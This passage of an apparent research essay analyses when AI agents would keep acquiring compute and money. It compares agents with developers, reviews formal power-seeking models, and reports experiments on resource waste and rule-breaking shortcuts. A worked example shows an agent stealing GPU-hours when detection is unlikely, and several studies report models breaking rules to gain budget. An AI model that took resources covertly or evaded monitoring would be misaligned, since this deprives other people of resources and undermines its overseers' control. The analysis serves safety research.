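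| Ruin | Bankruptcy, which owners survive | Shutdown, which may end all it can achieve | Less likely, unless it expects a shutdown anyway |
| Time horizon | Contracts of up to 20 years | From minutes to no end date | Less likely with a deadline, likelier without one |

Developers' stakes have grown because they have more customers, who use the models more. But most goals don't become more valuable every year. An agent that schedules a factory's deliveries, for example, gains about as much from a better schedule next year as it does this year. With fixed stakes, its spending would stay flat and its compute would grow only as chips got cheaper, so it is less likely than a developer to keep multiplying its resources.

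An AI agent is more likely than a developer to keep acquiring compute where monitoring is poor, and less likely where it is good. A developer has to pay for its chips, but an agent might use its operator's compute without being charged or break into someone else's. Breaking in carries an expected loss, equal to the chance that people notice multiplied by what the agent would then lose. An agent with logarithmic returns that became ten times better at avoiding detection would therefore take roughly ten times as much.

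Anthropic could sell shares to pay for compute. An AI agent cannot legally do that or borrow in its own name, so its budget is usually whatever its operator assigns, which makes exponential growth less likely. If an agent could earn money and reinvest it, its budget could grow as a company's does.

A developer that buys one more chip gives up something else it values, such as another engineer. An agent with a single goal may have no other use for what it holds, so it is more likely to put everything into acquiring more. Operators can change this by making the agent bear the cost. In *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025) let game-playing agents control when they used compute and showed them what it cost. With the same training budget, these agents played 75% of the Atari games better than agents without that information and used a third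 as much compute on average.

Competition makes developers spend a larger share of what they expect to earn. An agent without rivals lacks this pressure, so it is less likely to keep buying resources. But rivals also make control harder to gain. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, contrasts an agent among many powerful parties, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options, with an agent that has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome. He expects most agents in the second position to find power tempting, unless they can already expect to do very well without it or the attempt would require too great a sacrifice. An agent that far ahead would be more likely to keep acquiring resources, but developers' spending is not evidence about such a case, because no developer is in that position.

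A developer can use compute to serve customers, and the returns from doing so don't fall until it has met demand. An AI agent that uses compute only for its own thinking gets falling returns from the start, so it is less likely to keep multiplying its compute. An agent that runs a business would take on that business's customers and its reasons to grow.

When a company goes bankrupt, its shareholders lose what they invested but keep their other property, whereas an AI agent that loses everything may have nothing left to pursue its goal with. If the agent's benefit is exactly logarithmic, losing everything is infinitely bad, because ln *C* falls without limit as *C* approaches zero, so no gain would justify even a tiny chance of it. The risk of ruin therefore makes the agent less likely to acquire resources in risky ways, unless it expects its operator to shut it down anyway and so has little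 to lose by trying.

Buying a resource can pay off only if the buyer has long enough to use it. If a machine takes 100 days to earn back its price, an agent whose task ends in ten days shouldn't buy it. Some of Anthropic's contracts run for 20 years, and an agent with no end date could plan even further ahead. An agent is therefore less likely than a developer to keep acquiring resources if it has a deadline, and more likely if its goal is open-ended.

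### An agent that stops and an agent that doesn't

Suppose an agent has ten days to choose a material for a heat shield. Each time it doubles the compute it uses for simulations, the choice improves by an amount worth about $2,080, so its stakes are $3,000. GPUs rent for $2 an hour, so the best amount is 3,000/2, or 1,500 GPU-hours, which seven GPUs can supply in ten days. The agent rents those hours and stops. After it hands in its answer, more compute is worth nothing to it.

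Now suppose the agent could also take GPU-hours from another team without paying. At 1,500 hours, its work is worth 3,000 × ln 1,500, or about $22,000. If each stolen hour brings a one-in-1,000 chance that someone notices and cancels the project, the hour costs the agent about $22 in expected losses. That is 11 times the rent, so the agent rents instead. If the chance were one in 100,000, a stolen hour would cost about 22 cents at first, and the agent would take about 11,000 hours before stopping, about seven times as many as it would have rented.

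A second agent has to keep improving a climate forecast, with no end date, and gains one point each time it doubles its compute. It starts with 100 units of compute and earns enough from paid work to buy 10% more each month. It has no other use for the money, so it reinvests everything. Its compute doubles about every seven months. After five years it has about 300 times its starting compute and has gained about eight points. It keeps buying more until the price rises, for example because chips or electricity run short or because people object.

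Both agents have logarithmic returns, so their returns can't explain why one stops and the other continues. A small penalty on each unit held would eventually stop the second agent. Suppose it cares slightly about the electricity that other people go without, and loses a ten-thousandth of a point for each unit it holds. It would then stop at about 14,400 units, after 52 months. If it cared a tenth as much, it would keep growing for about two more years.

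### Formal work on seeking resources

Mathematical models of AI agents mostly support the claim that agents would seek resources, but they show much less about how much an agent would want. One of the earliest is a 2016 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. As Tarsney describes it, an agent divides its resources among the separate regions of its world, and what it does at one step generates resources for the next. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concluded that such an agent will generally use up even regions whose condition doesn't matter to it, if it gains more resources than it uses in doing so. Like the agent with the climate forecast, theirs can reinvest what it gains and always has a use for more. Tarsney objects that results built on such specific assumptions about an agent's environment and goals give only limited support to a general claim about agents.

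Tarsney's own model makes fewer assumptions. An agent faces a series of choices and chance events, and its power is the range of probabilities over final outcomes that it can bring about. If more money, energy or compute widens this range in every direction, an agent with randomly chosen goals will almost certainly want more of it, and will accept a small enough risk to get it. The result holds even for an agent whose benefit has a fixed maximum, so it doesn't depend on logarithmic returns. Tarsney calls the assumption that resources widen the range in every direction an idealisation, because most real choices give up some possibilities to gain others.

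He also proves that nobody can rank every situation by how much power it gives without knowing something about the agent's goals. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25% and leaves the rest at about 8% each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one should take the first option, which makes a good result certain instead of 92% likely. An agent that wants only one of the ten should take the second, which gives it a 25% chance instead of 11%. For the same reason, a developer's preference for compute over other resources may not carry over to an agent with different goals.

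The philosopher Gallow, whom Tarsney quotes, is more sceptical. He accepts that some goals are useful to almost any agent but doesn't count power among them. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then every agent has a reason to want it, but this is an uninteresting consequence of the definition. The disagreement matters here because developers pay for their compute, so a result about abilities that require no sacrifice can't explain why they buy it or when they would stop.

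*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) also points out that most statements of the instrumental convergence thesis claim only that resources are useful for many goals. That doesn't imply anything about how far an agent would go to get them. Most people sometimes pursue money, but few try to acquire all of it. The argument that AI agents would permanently disempower humanity needs the much stronger claim that many agents would pursue resources to that extreme. The inference from logarithmic returns to wanting exponentially more resources also doesn't show how far an agent would go, because it leaves out the cost of each doubling. Tarsney leaves open how often an agent would seek power when it was unlikely to succeed and failure would leave it much worse off.

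### Experiments with AI models

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have AI models decide how much compute or money to buy at a stated price with diminishing returns. Such a test would show whether a model buys twice as much when the price halves, and whether it stops buying at some point. The available experiments each test part of this.

In the closest experiment, reported in *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, up to 10 units at each of 100 steps to divide between two stocks. The reward for each stock rose with the logarithm of its size, and a penalty grew with the gap between them. In ten trials per model, both models tended to pile up one stock and neglect the other, often after a sensible start.

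In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku began at step 11 to put all 10 units per step into the first stock, and it ended with 1,076 units in one stock and 154 in the other. With 615 in each, its total logarithmic reward would have been about a third higher. Its last step brought less than one point of reward and a penalty of 460. A model responding to its returns wouldn't do this. Among other explanations, Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been repeating their own earlier actions. The units were free and limited to 10 a step, so the experiment can't show when a model would stop buying.

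A ceiling on the benefit didn't reliably stop the models either. In another task, they had to keep two quantities near a target of 100, with penalties for going too far above or below it. In one trial, GPT-4o mini pushed one quantity almost 11,000 above the target. Both models mostly succeeded when they had only one quantity to manage.

Newer models also waste resources that are free to them. In *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova et al., 2026), AI agents were given several simulated GPUs and research questions to answer, with no mention of time in the instructions. In one task, an agent had to decide which of nine training methods to adopt. Within half an hour, it was clear that eight couldn't pass, so a careful engineer would have needed 4 hours. Claude Opus 5.5 ran all 50 training runs to the end, which took 19 hours. It got the right answer but used GPU time worth about $520 at cloud prices,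 while the agent itself cost about $2 to run.

Across eight models, the agents used 52% of their GPU time for work the answer needed and 22% for work it didn't, and left the GPUs idle for the other 26%. Poor planning explains this waste better than an appetite for free compute, since an agent with that appetite wouldn't leave a quarter of its compute unused. Asking the agents to finish faster didn't fix the problem, but software that made them plan first removed over 80% of the extra time. Pakhomov and colleagues chose tasks on which waste persisted, so the wasted shares are probably higher than in ordinary research. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise notes that its proof about free options doesn't show whether a trained system uses them well.

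Research agents also keep using compute after their results stop improving. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents' results typically levelled off after about nine hours, and they used much of their compute after that on retries, debugging and repeated experiments. Again, the agents didn't choose how much compute to buy.

*Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) does include a price, but for software tools rather than compute. The model qwen-plus chose which tools to acquire for 67 retail tasks, knowing what each cost, and didn't manage the trade-off well. A trained rule for deciding when to stop acquiring tools did better. Agents that used the rule's choices completed 42 of the tasks, compared with 44 for agents that had all the tools. Qwen-plus is one model, tested with one prompt, so its result is slight evidence about models in general.

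*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether ten models would break rules to get what a task required. Each office task had an official procedure and a shortcut, which the rules usually forbade. Some shortcuts gave the agent more budget or computing time. The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 trials (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of those cases. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. Because the models could take a shortcut only to finish a particular task, the rates don't show whether they would have kept acquiring resources once they had enough.
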